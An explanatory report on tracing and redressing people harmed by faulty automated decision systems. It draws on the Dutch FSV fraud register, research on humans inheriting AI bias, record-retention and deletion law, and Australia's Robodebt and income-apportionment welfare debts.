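The tax authority, Belastingdienst, began writing to people in FSV in March 2021. In its template letter, *Uw gegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, it apologises, gives the date the system was switched off and admits that misused entries led to refusals of debt settlements. It also invites anyone who suspects they were harmed to come forward.

About 1,000 people reported that they had been denied a debt settlement because of FSV, but none could prove it from the documents they had, according to the Tweede Kamer memorandum. The authority had sent its refusals to debt counsellors, so most applicants had never received the letter they needed as proof. Staff found most of the wrongful refusals by checking about 430,000 old letters by hand and selecting some 50,000 people for closer examination.

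The redress law took effect on 1 July 2025, under the *Besluit van 18 juni 2025 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2025). The government says it had no legal duty to pay and calls the scheme voluntary. The scheme covers refusals from 2014 onwards, because the files for 2012 and 2013 no longer exist. For people who still have problem debts, a counsellor negotiates a new settlement and the tax authority pays the creditors what the debtor would have had to contribute.

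In early 2023 the government expected to be handling individual cases into 2024, but staff will now be reassessing 2,250 files until the second quarter of 2027, according to a progress report to parliament from September 2026, *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026). The reassessment is meant to match the approach taken in the separate childcare-benefit recovery. The deadline for the new settlements passed on 1 July 2026 before everyone eligible had received help, because more people were eligible than expected, the authority had issued its decisions late, and each settlement takes 8 to 14 months. The government wants to extend the deadline to 1 July 2028, which requires another change in the law.

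Other groups have separate remedies. According to the record of the vaste commissie voor Financiën, people whose sensitive or criminal data in FSV led to some action against them receive €375. The government also planned to compensate people whose tax returns the authority had selected on personal characteristics, in breach of a fundamental right, and then corrected. The corrections were right in substance, because these people had been unable to justify a deduction, but the state secretary for finance reasoned that without the improper selection nobody would have checked or corrected the returns. This applies a counterfactual test to the whole process, which is more generous to the taxpayer than testing only the final answer.

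### Habits that people keep

Copies and codes can at least be searched for. It is harder to find out whether a system has changed how its users think.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In three experiments, volunteers sorted simulated tissue images according to whether the patient had an invented disease. Some had help from a supposed AI that consistently made the same mistake on one type of image, while others worked alone. Those with the AI followed many of its wrong recommendations, and they kept making its mistake when they later classified images on their own.

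The result is directly relevant to stopping an AI system because the error remained after the experimenters removed the AI. It may not carry over fully to a bank or a benefits office. The task was artificial, and the researchers measured the effect shortly after the help ended, so they could not tell whether it would fade within weeks. Loan officers have more experience to weigh against a bad recommendation, but they also see far more recommendations than a volunteer does in one session, which could strengthen the habit.

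Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) found a similar effect with different tasks in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men. Afterwards they were more likely than before to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. This supports the idea that exposure to a biased system can shift later judgments, but it is not a replication of Vicente and Matute's experiments.

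The closest evidence for hiring is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with or without advice from a simulated language model. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The study did not test whether this preference lasted after the advice stopped, so it cannot show that recruiters would stay biased after an employer switched the software off.

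These experiments make lasting bias plausible but give no reliable estimate of its size in real offices. An organisation can still take simple precautions. If Ruth's bank reconsiders her application, it can assign an officer who never worked with the faulty software and hide the old score and refusal from that officer. It can also give the same few test files to officers who used the software and officers who did not, and compare their answers.

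### Old decisions as training data

A failed system's outputs can also shape its replacement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the tax authority used FSV in several models for estimating fraud by businesses while the register was still running. PwC noted that analyses of FSV data mixed proven fraud with suspicion. A model built on such data groups people accused by anonymous callers with those caught by investigators.

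Lending and hiring have a further difficulty, which Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A *label* is the known outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

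Suppose Ruth's bank has records of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 800 had been in the same job for years and 200 had recently changed employers, as Ruth had. In both groups, 90% would have repaid. Because of the income fault, the old software approved 700 of the first group but only 20 of the second.

| | Settled in a job | Recently changed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would have repaid | 90% | 90% |
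| Approved by the old software | 700 | 20 |
| Outcome unknown | 100 | 180 |

If the bank trains a new model to imitate its past decisions, in which 88% of settled applicants were approved but only 10% of job-changers were, the model will learn to treat a recent change of job as a strong reason to refuse. Correcting the income calculation doesn't solve this, because the fault is now in the approvals and refusals that the model learns from.

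Training on repayments is better, but it leaves the bank with only 20 job-changers to learn from. Suppose the bank lends to a group when the model predicts that at least 85% will repay. On average, 18 of the 20 (90%) will have repaid, which is enough. But there is a 13% chance that 16 or fewer did, just by chance, and the model would then put the group's repayment rate at 80% or below and refuse every job-changer. With 700 settled borrowers, a chance shortfall that large is almost impossible. The 20 may also be unusual, since they were approved despite the fault and probably had particularly high incomes.

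This kind of mistake tends to last. The bank discovers a wrong approval when the payments stop, but if the new model wrongly refuses all job-changers, the bank has no repayment records from them that would reveal the error. Ruth may be paying off her 19% loan on time, but the other lender has that record, and her own bank's training data shows only a refusal.

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, a technique called *reject inference*. In *Fighting sampling bias*, Nikita Kozodoi, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2025) tested improved versions. They checked the results against data from a randomised trial in which a lender had approved some applicants regardless of their scores. They concluded that reject inference is difficult and improves a scoring model only modestly. Lenders gained more from allowing for the missing outcomes when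 judging how well a model worked.

The bank can observe the missing outcomes directly by lending to a small random group of people whom the model would refuse, though it must accept some extra defaults. It can also go back to the 2,400 people it wrongly refused, lend to those who still want a loan, and learn how they repay. It should therefore correct its old decisions before it trains a successor on them. The new data will still be incomplete, because many of the people it wrongly refused will have borrowed elsewhere by then.

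The bias can also pass into a new system without training data, when staff write its rules from experience. In August 2025 the Dutch privacy regulator raised concerns about the tools the tax authority now uses to select returns and applications for manual checks. For more than half of them, according to *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1*, the selection criteria rested on general experience or lacked adequate documentation. The authority also did not regularly check the tools for discrimination. Staff working under a faulty system mostly found errors among the people they were told to check, so their experience is a poor guide to whom the next system should select. The authority aims to test 40 of the tools in 2026 and the rest by the end of 2027. It has not changed any tools as a result of the tests finished so far, and the regulator is reviewing the results.

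## Tracing the people and decisions affected

Ruth's bank knows that its software miscalculated some applicants' incomes, but it has not yet found out that Ruth's was one of them. It has to identify the affected applicants before it can write to her or reconsider her application.

### From a fault to a list of names

If the records are complete, the bank's analysts can do most of this work by computer. They first define the fault, which here affects anyone who had recently changed employers. They then recalculate the income of all 24,000 refused applicants from the pay and job start dates on file, and score them again. Suppose the correction changes 4,000 scores and lifts 2,400 of them to 600 or above. Those 2,400 people go on the list for re-decision. The bank would have refused the other 1,600 anyway, though it still holds wrong income figures for them. If the bank also used scores to set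 interest rates, the analysts would have to search the approvals too, since some borrowers would be paying too much.

The search depends on several kinds of record. A *provenance record* is a log that links these records for every decision and notes later uses of the decision. Ruth's case shows what the bank loses with each missing item.

| Missing record | What the bank cannot do |
|---|---|
| Input data: her pay and the date she started her job | Recalculate her income or show that the 540 was wrong |
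| Software version | Tell whether the faulty calculation or an earlier, sound one produced her score |
| Output: the 540 | Show that the score put her below the threshold |
| Human action: what the loan officer read and noted | Tell whether the officer refused her because of the score or for another reason, such as an unpaid debt |
| Final decision | Separate her from low scorers whom officers approved anyway |
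| Recipients | Find the overdraft refusal, or warn anyone else who received the score |
| Contact details | Tell her |

Ruth could fill some of these gaps herself, since she probably has her payslips and may have kept the refusal letter. She cannot supply the software version or the officer's notes. The bank also has to reach her before she can supply anything, so losing her address could do more damage than losing her income data.

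Tracing who received a system's data is laborious. The Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) had no log of who exported entries from its fraud register, FSV, so it asked staff to report any lists of risk or fraud signals they held. Its *Bijlage 1*, a progress report to parliament from early 2021, gives a response rate of 97.5%. The replies turned up 211 lists and six applications. Of the first 63 lists for which staff gave further details, 21 related to risk signals. The response rate was encouraging, but the method still relied on employees recognising such a list and admitting they had it.

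### How long the records last

Ruth's bank took 40 weeks to find its fault, and other faults take far longer to find. When the Dutch tax authority examined its intensive-supervision code, it looked back over ten tax years, which is longer than the legal minimums for keeping records.

| Rule | Main records covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring and benefits | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | 6 months |
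| US federal employment rule | Application forms and other hiring records | 1 year |
| US federal credit rule | Consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them | 25 months |
| California employment rule | Hiring records, including automated-decision data | 4 years |

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A regulator could argue that logs from software used to decide on three-year loans should be kept for longer than the minimum. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so an employer that rents its screening software may hold few of them. Data-protection law can also override the minimum. Banks must keep their logs with the documents that EU financial-services law requires. The EU's 2026 amendment did not change the six-month minimum.

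The Act also prescribes no format or specific fields for logs, only three purposes they must serve, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Those purposes concern monitoring the system and its risks, so a log could serve all three and still omit the officer's decision or Ruth's address.

US lenders must keep records for longer. *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a rule of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, sets the period at 25 months from the day the lender notifies the applicant of its decision, which would cover Ruth's 40 weeks. However, if a lender decides mechanically from typed-in data, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets it keep only that data. If an applicant wrote her job start date on the form and nobody typed it in, the lender could lawfully discard the one fact that would identify her as affected.

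The 25 months also end well before the right to sue does. The U.S. Code allows credit-discrimination claims for up to five years after a violation, so for almost three years an applicant can sue over a decision whose records the lender has lawfully destroyed. Discovering the problem late may not extend the deadline. In 2008, when the limit was two years, a federal appeals court held in *Archer v. Nissan Motor Acceptance Corporation* that time runs from the violation, not its discovery. For claims about credit reports, the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of courts; limitation of actions* sets a deadline of two years from discovery or five years from the violation, whichever comes first.

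Employers in the US can discard records sooner. The eCFR's *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept* requires them to keep hiring records for one year after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records, including the applications of everyone who sought the same job, until the case ends. A single charge can therefore preserve evidence for all the candidates for that job, though not necessarily for people whom the same software rejected for other jobs.

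California has gone further. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced that, from 1 October 2025, employers must keep records for at least four years, double the regulation's previous minimum (Mayer Brown, 2025). State statute also requires four years for applicants' records (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025), so the regulation's more useful step is to name automated-decision data expressly. This includes data about individual applicants and data reflecting employment decisions (California Employers Association, *AI and Employee Data*, 2026). Employers must also keep their selection criteria, which may preserve the decision rule as well as its results.

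The US federal rules require a company to keep records for longer when it faces an investigation, a charge or a lawsuit. They do not require this when a company discovers its own fault before anyone has complained, although US courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it foresees a lawsuit.

### When logs expire before anyone finds the fault

Suppose Ruth's bank deletes each log after 26 weeks, about the minimum that the AI Act will set for employers and benefits agencies.

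| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The bank refuses Ruth |
| 31 | It deletes the log of her application |
| 40 | It finds the fault and stops the software. The logs from weeks 1 to 14 are gone |
| 50 | If nobody has halted deletion, the logs from weeks 1 to 24 are gone |

By week 40 the bank has lost the logs of 28,000 applications, 840 of which it wrongly refused. It can still trace the other 1,560 wrong refusals. But the deletion schedule keeps running after the software is switched off, and it removes the logs of another 60 wrong refusals every week. If managers spend ten weeks deciding how to respond, the number of wrong refusals without a log rises from 840 to 1,440. The bank should therefore suspend deletion on the day it finds the fault, before it works out who was affected.

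The bank still has Ruth's refusal on file, since it used that record when it refused her overdraft. The file shows that she is one of 8,400 people the bank refused in the first 14 weeks, but it doesn't show whether the fault caused her refusal.

### Deleting data and repairing harm

The Dutch tax authority faced this conflict with FSV. When it switched the register off in February 2020, it also deleted every entry from before 2014, which removed 111,099 of the 244,607 people in the register. It kept backups from before and after the clean-up. In September 2020 parliament's finance committee asked it to stop deleting any data from its systems so that investigators could examine it.

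The Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst, could preserve only some of its records. It had stopped destroying paper files in mid-2020, and its benefits department kept emails, management reports and case information. But the authority concluded that it could not stop all deletion at short notice, because nobody knew how that would affect its automated processes. Backing up every system was also difficult, because staff could read a backup only in a separate, identical environment. Restoring it to the live system would overwrite current data.

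The halt came too late for some people, because the authority had already destroyed about 9,000 benefits appeal files. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), a record of the government's answers to parliament, describes how staff might reconstruct them from scanned letters, formal benefit decisions and any copies the courts still held. The government explained that retention periods are based on what staff need for normal handling and appeals, and cannot always account for biased treatment that nobody yet suspects. That explanation is fair, and it suggests that being able to suspend deletion quickly matters as much as the length of the standard retention period.

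Australia's AI standard contains the same conflict, since it requires agencies to keep a retired system's records and also to wipe its servers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep "compliance records", but it is unclear whether these include individual scores. An agency could keep its test reports, wipe the scores and believe it had followed both instructions. It would do better to finish tracing the people affected before wiping the scores.

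The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. It first did so in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the aim is to stop companies from profiting from models trained on wrongfully obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes how the FTC later made the photo app Everalbum delete models built from its users' pictures and videos.

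The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how such an order affects people a system has already judged. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC charged the company with using facial recognition in stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*). VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that employees acting on false matches accused and harassed innocent customers. The FTC required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

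Deletion helps a wrongly accused customer because the company can no longer match her against the deleted images. But it does not identify her, clear her name or compensate her. The order also requires notice to consumers, which EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* describes as covering future processing. Without the image, she may also find it harder to prove that a false match led to the accusation. Similarly, an order to delete the scoring model at Ruth's bank would leave her refusal in force and destroy the software that analysts need to reproduce her score of 540.

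Deletion is a better fit when a company obtained its training data wrongly than when it used the model wrongly, a distinction the legal scholar Christina Lee draws in one of the articles that Jotwell reviews. The FTC may be moving away from deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures". On the same day, the agency released a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that requires no deletion, according to Law360's version of the report.

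The privacy case for deletion is still strong. Of the 80,000 people whose finances Ruth's bank has on file, 77,600 were not wrongly refused, and keeping their data to help the other 2,400 exposes them to leaks and misuse. FSV is a more serious example, because it held unproven suspicions that thousands of employees could read. Someone falsely labelled a fraudster might reasonably prefer to have the label deleted, even if that meant losing a chance of compensation.

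Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, unless it is needed for legal claims. Article 18 lets them ask an organisation, in certain circumstances, to keep their data but not otherwise use it, for example when they need it for a legal claim.

The tax authority took an approach close to this second option with the FSV backups. It moved them to a secure environment, removed employees' old access rights and created two new roles for answering people's requests to see their data. Investigators who wanted a copy needed permission from a director-general. The chief information security officer oversaw the procedure and periodically reviewed whether to delete the copies.

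Such an archive needs an end date, or it may in effect become the old register again. The authority planned to keep the copies until nobody needed them, which doesn't set a date. Its reassessment of refused debt settlements alone will last until 2027, seven years after the switch-off. The authority also needs to know what it has kept. In September 2020 staff discovered a hidden archive inside FSV containing entries they had thought deleted. They had to add 334 people to the count and reopen access requests they had already answered, though none of the answers turned out to be wrong.

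An organisation can also reduce the conflict by keeping less data. A short index of names, addresses, dates, software versions, scores and outcomes would let Ruth's bank find her without storing her payslips. She would have to supply those herself, which won't work for people who have thrown theirs away.

### Finding people without good logs

The bank still has to deal with the 8,400 people it refused in the first 14 weeks, about 840 of whom it should have approved. It can estimate the number of wrong refusals by *sampling*. If it obtains payslips from a random 400 of the 8,400 and finds 40 wrong refusals, it can estimate a total of roughly 600 to 1,080. The bank can plan a budget from that range, but it will have identified only 40 of the people it wrongly refused.

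The Dutch tax authority combined sampling with a full review when it checked its intensive-supervision code. Specialists examined returns one by one for taxpayers the code had selected in seven to ten of the past ten years, and sampled the returns of those selected in one to six. This concentrated their effort on the people selected most often, but someone wrongly selected in six years might never have had their case examined.

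To find individuals, the bank can use a *proxy criterion*, something it can still observe that tends to accompany the fault. Many applicants have their salary paid into an account at the bank, so it could look for people whose salary began to come from a different employer shortly before they applied. If this picked out 1,500 of the 8,400, including 700 of the 840, the bank would miss 140 people and wrongly include 800. It would also need a legal basis for using account data for this purpose.

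A proxy can fit much worse than that. According to Belastingdienst, only 2,482 (25%) of the 9,865 parents who had applied for redress over Dutch childcare benefits were in FSV. If the authority had used FSV to choose whom to help, it would have left out three-quarters of the applicants, presumably including many with valid claims. An entry did not prove mistreatment either. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the government did not treat FSV registration by itself as biased treatment, and looked for other signs, such as a sweeping demand for evidence.

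An *open call* invites people to come forward, so it needs no proxy. Like a right to contest, it works only if they suspect a problem. By 15 January 2021, the tax authority, excluding its benefits department, had received 280 requests from people asking whether they were in FSV or similar systems, or about one for every 870 people in the register. The authority had not yet begun writing to people in the register.

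Even this low number of requests caused delays, because each employee completed only about eight a month. Staff had to consult every system and phone each person, and the calls averaged two hours. At that pace, answering everyone in FSV would have taken more than 2,500 years of staff time.

For the bank's 8,400 refused applicants, the methods compare as follows, if 5% respond to an open call:

| Method | People on the list | Wrongly refused but missed | Wrongly included |
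|---|---|---|---|
| Include everyone refused | 8,400 | 0 | 7,560 |
| Proxy: recent change of employer in account data | 1,500 | 140 | 800 |
| Open call | 420 | 798 | 378 |

A person the bank misses may go on paying 19% interest to another lender, while wrongly including someone takes the bank perhaps an hour of checking and may raise that person's hopes for nothing. Using the proxy instead of the full list would avoid 6,900 checks but miss 140 people.

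The bank can do better by combining methods. It can check the 1,500 from their account records without waiting for a reply, and write to the other 6,900. If 40% of those reply, and the people it wronged are as likely to reply as the rest, it finds another 56 of the missing 140. That brings the total to 756 of the 840, or 90%, with 4,260 checks instead of 8,400.

The list can be broad if it is only used to decide who receives a letter, because a mistake does little harm. If it is used to decide who receives money, each case normally needs to be checked, unless the sums are so small that checking would cost more than paying everyone on the list.

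## Whether past decisions remain valid in law

Once Ruth's bank has its list, it can offer loans to the people on it, because its refusals had no legal force. A public agency has less freedom, because a benefit refusal or a debt notice is an official act whose legal effects can continue even after everyone agrees that the method behind it was unlawful.

Australia responded in nearly opposite ways to two unlawful methods of calculating welfare debts. The government refunded or cancelled the debts based on the first method, Robodebt, but parliament passed a law that validated past calculations made with the second, income apportionment. Both methods used fixed arithmetic and involved no machine learning.

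### Void, voidable and final decisions

Suppose Ruth had applied to a public agency for housing benefit, and the agency had refused her because of the same income fault. If the agency's method was unlawful, the refusal could have one of three legal statuses.

| Status | What it means | What Ruth has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Void | In law, the agency never made a decision | In theory nothing, since her application is still waiting for an answer |
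| Voidable | The refusal counts until a court, a tribunal or the agency sets it aside | Challenge it, usually before a deadline |
| Final | The deadline has passed or she has lost her last appeal, and the refusal binds her even if it was wrong | Persuade the agency to use any power it has to reopen the case |

Legal systems differ on when an unlawful decision is void. German law treats an administrative decision as void only if its error is both serious and obvious. Any other unlawful decision takes effect, and it becomes final if the person affected does not object in time, usually within a month. Australian courts are readier to call a decision void. In *Bhardwaj*, a 2002 immigration case, the High Court held that a tribunal's decision was legally no decision at all because it contained a *jurisdictional error*, a mistake that takes the decision-maker outside its legal powers. The tribunal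 could therefore decide the case again.

In practice, a void decision can do as much damage as a valid one. Officials keep acting on it until someone establishes the error, and a person who has paid a void debt still has to get the money back. Courts often leave a decision in place despite a legal error if the error made no difference to the result, which is a form of the counterfactual test.

The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) explains that the statute itself creates a welfare debt whenever the agency pays someone more than they were entitled to. An official decides only whether to send a notice demanding the money. Setting aside the notice therefore does not erase a real overpayment, and sending one does not create a debt if there was no overpayment. Before sending a notice, the official must form a reasonable opinion about the debt,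 based on the available information and a correct understanding of the law. Robodebt failed this requirement mainly because its information was inadequate, and income apportionment failed it because it relied on a misunderstanding of the law.

### Why a wrong decision can become final

If every decision stayed open forever, an agency could never finalize its accounts. People also rely on decisions. A tenant signs a lease because the agency has approved her rent support, and reopening that approval years later would hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Reopening old cases also takes staff time away from new claims.

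These reasons are weaker when the decision took something away. Hardly anyone will have relied on Ruth's refusal, so the main reason to keep it is cost.

The main argument for reopening past decisions is legality. An agency has only the powers the law gives it, and if it keeps money it had no right to demand, it continues to benefit from its own breach. Another argument is equal treatment. If two people received the same unlawful refusal and only one appealed, treating the refusals as final leaves the other worse off for having trusted the agency.

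Courts and legislatures differ on when a final decision must be reopened. In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a case about a Dutch poultry exporter that had to repay subsidies, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities do not in principle have to reopen a final decision that conflicts with EU law. It allowed an exception under several conditions, one of which is that the person had already lost in a court of last resort, so someone who never appealed cannot use it.

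German social law is far more generous. An authority that wrongly refused a benefit must withdraw the refusal even after it has become final, including when the person did not appeal. It generally pays arrears for no more than four years, which limits the cost.

### Robodebt: refunds for a whole class

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where the agency had no payslips or similar evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

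In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had not validly raised a debt against Deanna Amato, who had challenged it. Her average income could not show what she had earned in any given fortnight, so it could not show that the agency had overpaid her. The concession formally settled only her case, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging.

The government then reversed these debts as a class. It refunded or reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaged tax data, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it found that the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The refunds did not depend on proof that each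 person had been paid correctly. This avoided hundreds of thousands of individual reviews, but it probably let some people who had received too much keep the money.

The class excluded about 202,000 people in the same programme because staff had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements. Those debts remained payable, and the Parliamentary Library thinks many of them probably relied on income apportionment.

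Refunds did not cover the harm that the demands had caused. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from the benefits agency Services Australia, records about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. A court had approved that settlement, but it was not final, and the claimants' law firm appealed in 2024. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the first settlement had not taken account of evidence that a royal commission later uncovered, including attempts by officials to mislead investigations.

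On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect to start paying in mid-2028 the claimants who chose an individual assessment. Registration closed in May 2026. Garbutt-Young puts the number of people affected at about 450,000, so fewer than a third of them will receive any of the new money.

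### Income apportionment: millions of small errors

Income apportionment was older and less crude than Robodebt, and it used real payslips. Until December 2020, the law counted wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. Many payslips spanned two benefit fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, so officials assumed that the person had earned the same amount every day.

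Matthew Chaplin, a student with a casual job at a grocery store, earned A$473.55 in the week from Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August 2014. One of his benefit fortnights ended on the Wednesday. Apportionment spreads his pay evenly over the seven days, at A$67.65 a day, which puts three days' pay (A$202.95) in the first fortnight and four days' (A$270.60) in the second. If he worked only at the weekend, all of his pay belonged in the second fortnight.

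How income is split between fortnights matters because benefits fall only when income in a fortnight passes a certain level. In a hypothetical case from the Parliamentary Library, a jobseeker would receive A$526.50 over two fortnights if officials counted her wages when she earned them, but A$463.80 if they spread the wages across both fortnights. A later review would have charged her the A$62.70 difference as a debt, although her earnings were the same.

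The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023) found that agencies had misread the law in this way from at least 2003. The government accepted that the practice was unlawful. The ombudsman also found that the agencies had honestly misunderstood the law, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), which examined the government's proposed response.

That response had to deal with about 5.5 million debts that apportionment may have affected, held by around 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion. These figures come from *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), a page from the Office of Impact Analysis, which checks the quality of government policy analyses. Only a manual review of each file can show whether apportionment affected the debt. People had fully repaid around 97% of the debts, which were 19 years old on average.

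Services Australia checked a sample to see how much difference the method made. Of 970 debts involving wages, 614 (63%) relied on apportionment. Staff could recalculate 410 of those, with the following results:

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| The debt should have been lower | 264 (64%) | A$194 too much |
| The debt should have been higher | 119 (29%) | A$180 too little |
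| The agency owed the person money | 15 (4%) | A$105 owed |
| No change | 12 (3%) | None |

The agencies told the Senate committee that 35% to 40% of the sampled cases would have had a slightly higher debt without apportionment, well above the 29% in the agency's own summary. The corrected figures were also mostly approximations, because only about 5% of the recalculations used evidence of the exact days worked. Most of the others counted wages in the fortnight when the employer paid them.

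If the sample is typical, apportionment inflated about 2.2 million debts by about A$430 million in total. This estimate is very rough, because the sample covered only debts since 2003 and left out files that staff could not recalculate. The problem was awkward because the typical loss was too small to justify an hour of an official's time, but the combined loss was close in size to the second Robodebt settlement.

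### The government's six options

The government's analysis considered six responses:

| Option | What happens to old debts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | They keep their unlawful basis, and people can challenge them | The status of millions of debts stays uncertain |
| Waive all potentially affected debts | The agency gives up its claim to them | Does little for the 97% already repaid unless refunds follow, and includes debts that were correct |
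| Identify and recalculate all affected debts | Each person gets a new figure | Staff must review 5.5 million files, and some debts would rise |
| Validate the method by law | They stand as calculated | People who paid too much get nothing |
| Validate it and waive some of the paused debts | Some people who have not yet paid are let off | People who paid promptly get nothing |
| Validate it and offer payments | They stand, but people can apply for a fixed sum | The sum does not depend on the person's actual loss |

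The government chose the last. It argued that recalculation would take thousands of officials away from current claimants for many years and distress people by reopening debts they had settled long ago. The minister put the cost in the billions of dollars. The Office of Impact Analysis rated the analysis "adequate" but said that better practice would have included more detailed figures for costs and benefits. The lack of detail is significant because cost was the main reason for rejecting recalculation.

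### What the validating law did

The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which took effect on 5 December 2025, provides that a decision is "taken never to have been" invalid merely because officials used apportionment. Parliament thus made decisions that had been open to challenge on this ground valid from the start, even where this removed rights people already had.

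The law does not validate Robodebt's averaging, though the Parliamentary Library finds it unclear what happens to Robodebt debts that staff had calculated by apportionment. The law also preserves claims under *general law*, which come from court-made law rather than the welfare statutes. An error other than apportionment can still be grounds for a review.

Officials making new calculations for the years before December 2020 must now try three methods in order. If the evidence shows when the person earned the wages, they count them in that fortnight. If it shows only which period the pay covered, they divide the pay across that period. If it shows neither, they count the pay in the fortnight when the person received it. The government planned to apply these rules to about 160,000 debts on which it had paused work.

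People with affected debts can apply for a payment for each one. The minister set out these amounts:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full debt |
| A$200 to A$2,000 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$5,000 | A$400 |
| Over A$5,000 | A$600 |

Because the payment depends on the size of the debt and not on the error, officials do not have to recalculate anything. It will be enough for many people, since half of the overcharges in the sample were below A$100. Some people whose debts were set too low will also be paid. People with large errors will lose out. Among sampled cases that had gone to a tribunal, the average overcharge was A$608, more than the maximum payment for one debt. The Parliamentary Library points out that paying by debt also has odd results, since someone with five debts of A$300 can receive A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 receives A$600.

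The scheme covers only debts for periods since September 2003, although the government accepts that the practice goes back to at least 1991. According to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with up to a year longer in special circumstances. The government expected about 900,000 people to apply. Anyone who accepts a payment releases the government from further claims about apportionment for that debt, including the general-law claim that the Act had preserved. In the speech *Strengthening Australia's social safety net*, Mascarenhas, a government member, defends this as a free choice because those who decline keep their rights. But most applicants have no way to find out the size of the error, which makes it hard to choose well.

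### What the High Court decided in Chaplin

Chaplin's case reached the High Court while parliament was changing the law. He had reported his pay after tax when he should have reported it before tax. In 2019, after tax records showed the difference, the agency demanded A$911.98. It later dropped apportionment and counted his wages when he received them, which reduced the debt to A$806.16.

He argued that this method was unlawful too. Everyone agreed that he had earned his wages before he received them, but his payslips did not show the days he worked and his employer had kept no record of them. If the agency could not show in which fortnight he had earned a payment, he said, it could not count that payment at all. The three approaches treat the week in August 2014 as follows:

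| Approach | Fortnight ending 6 August | Fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment | A$202.95 | A$270.60 |
| Fortnight of receipt | None | A$473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | None | None |

A dissenting judge in the lower court had agreed with Chaplin. In his view, the law gave each person a single correct entitlement, which should not depend on which documents survived. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) supported that position in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, a legal commentary written before the High Court ruled. They pointed out that the agency had powers to demand better records at the time but did not use them, and that it raised the debt years later, when the evidence was gone.

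On 17 June 2026 the High Court unanimously rejected the argument. It held that if officials knew someone had received wages but could not tell when the person had earned them, they had to count the wages in the fortnight the person received them. The judges could not accept that parliament meant officials to ignore income they knew about. They also agreed that the tribunal had misunderstood when Chaplin earned his wages. But its method had produced the same A$806.16, so the error was immaterial and its decision stood.

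The judgment does not make apportionment lawful, because the court never ruled on it. By then, neither side was defending it. Lye (2026), a statement by the head of the Department of Social Services, correctly reports that the court accepted his reading of the law, but that reading was the receipt method. If anything, the ruling fits poorly with apportionment, since it assigns each payment to one identifiable fortnight rather than spreading it over two.

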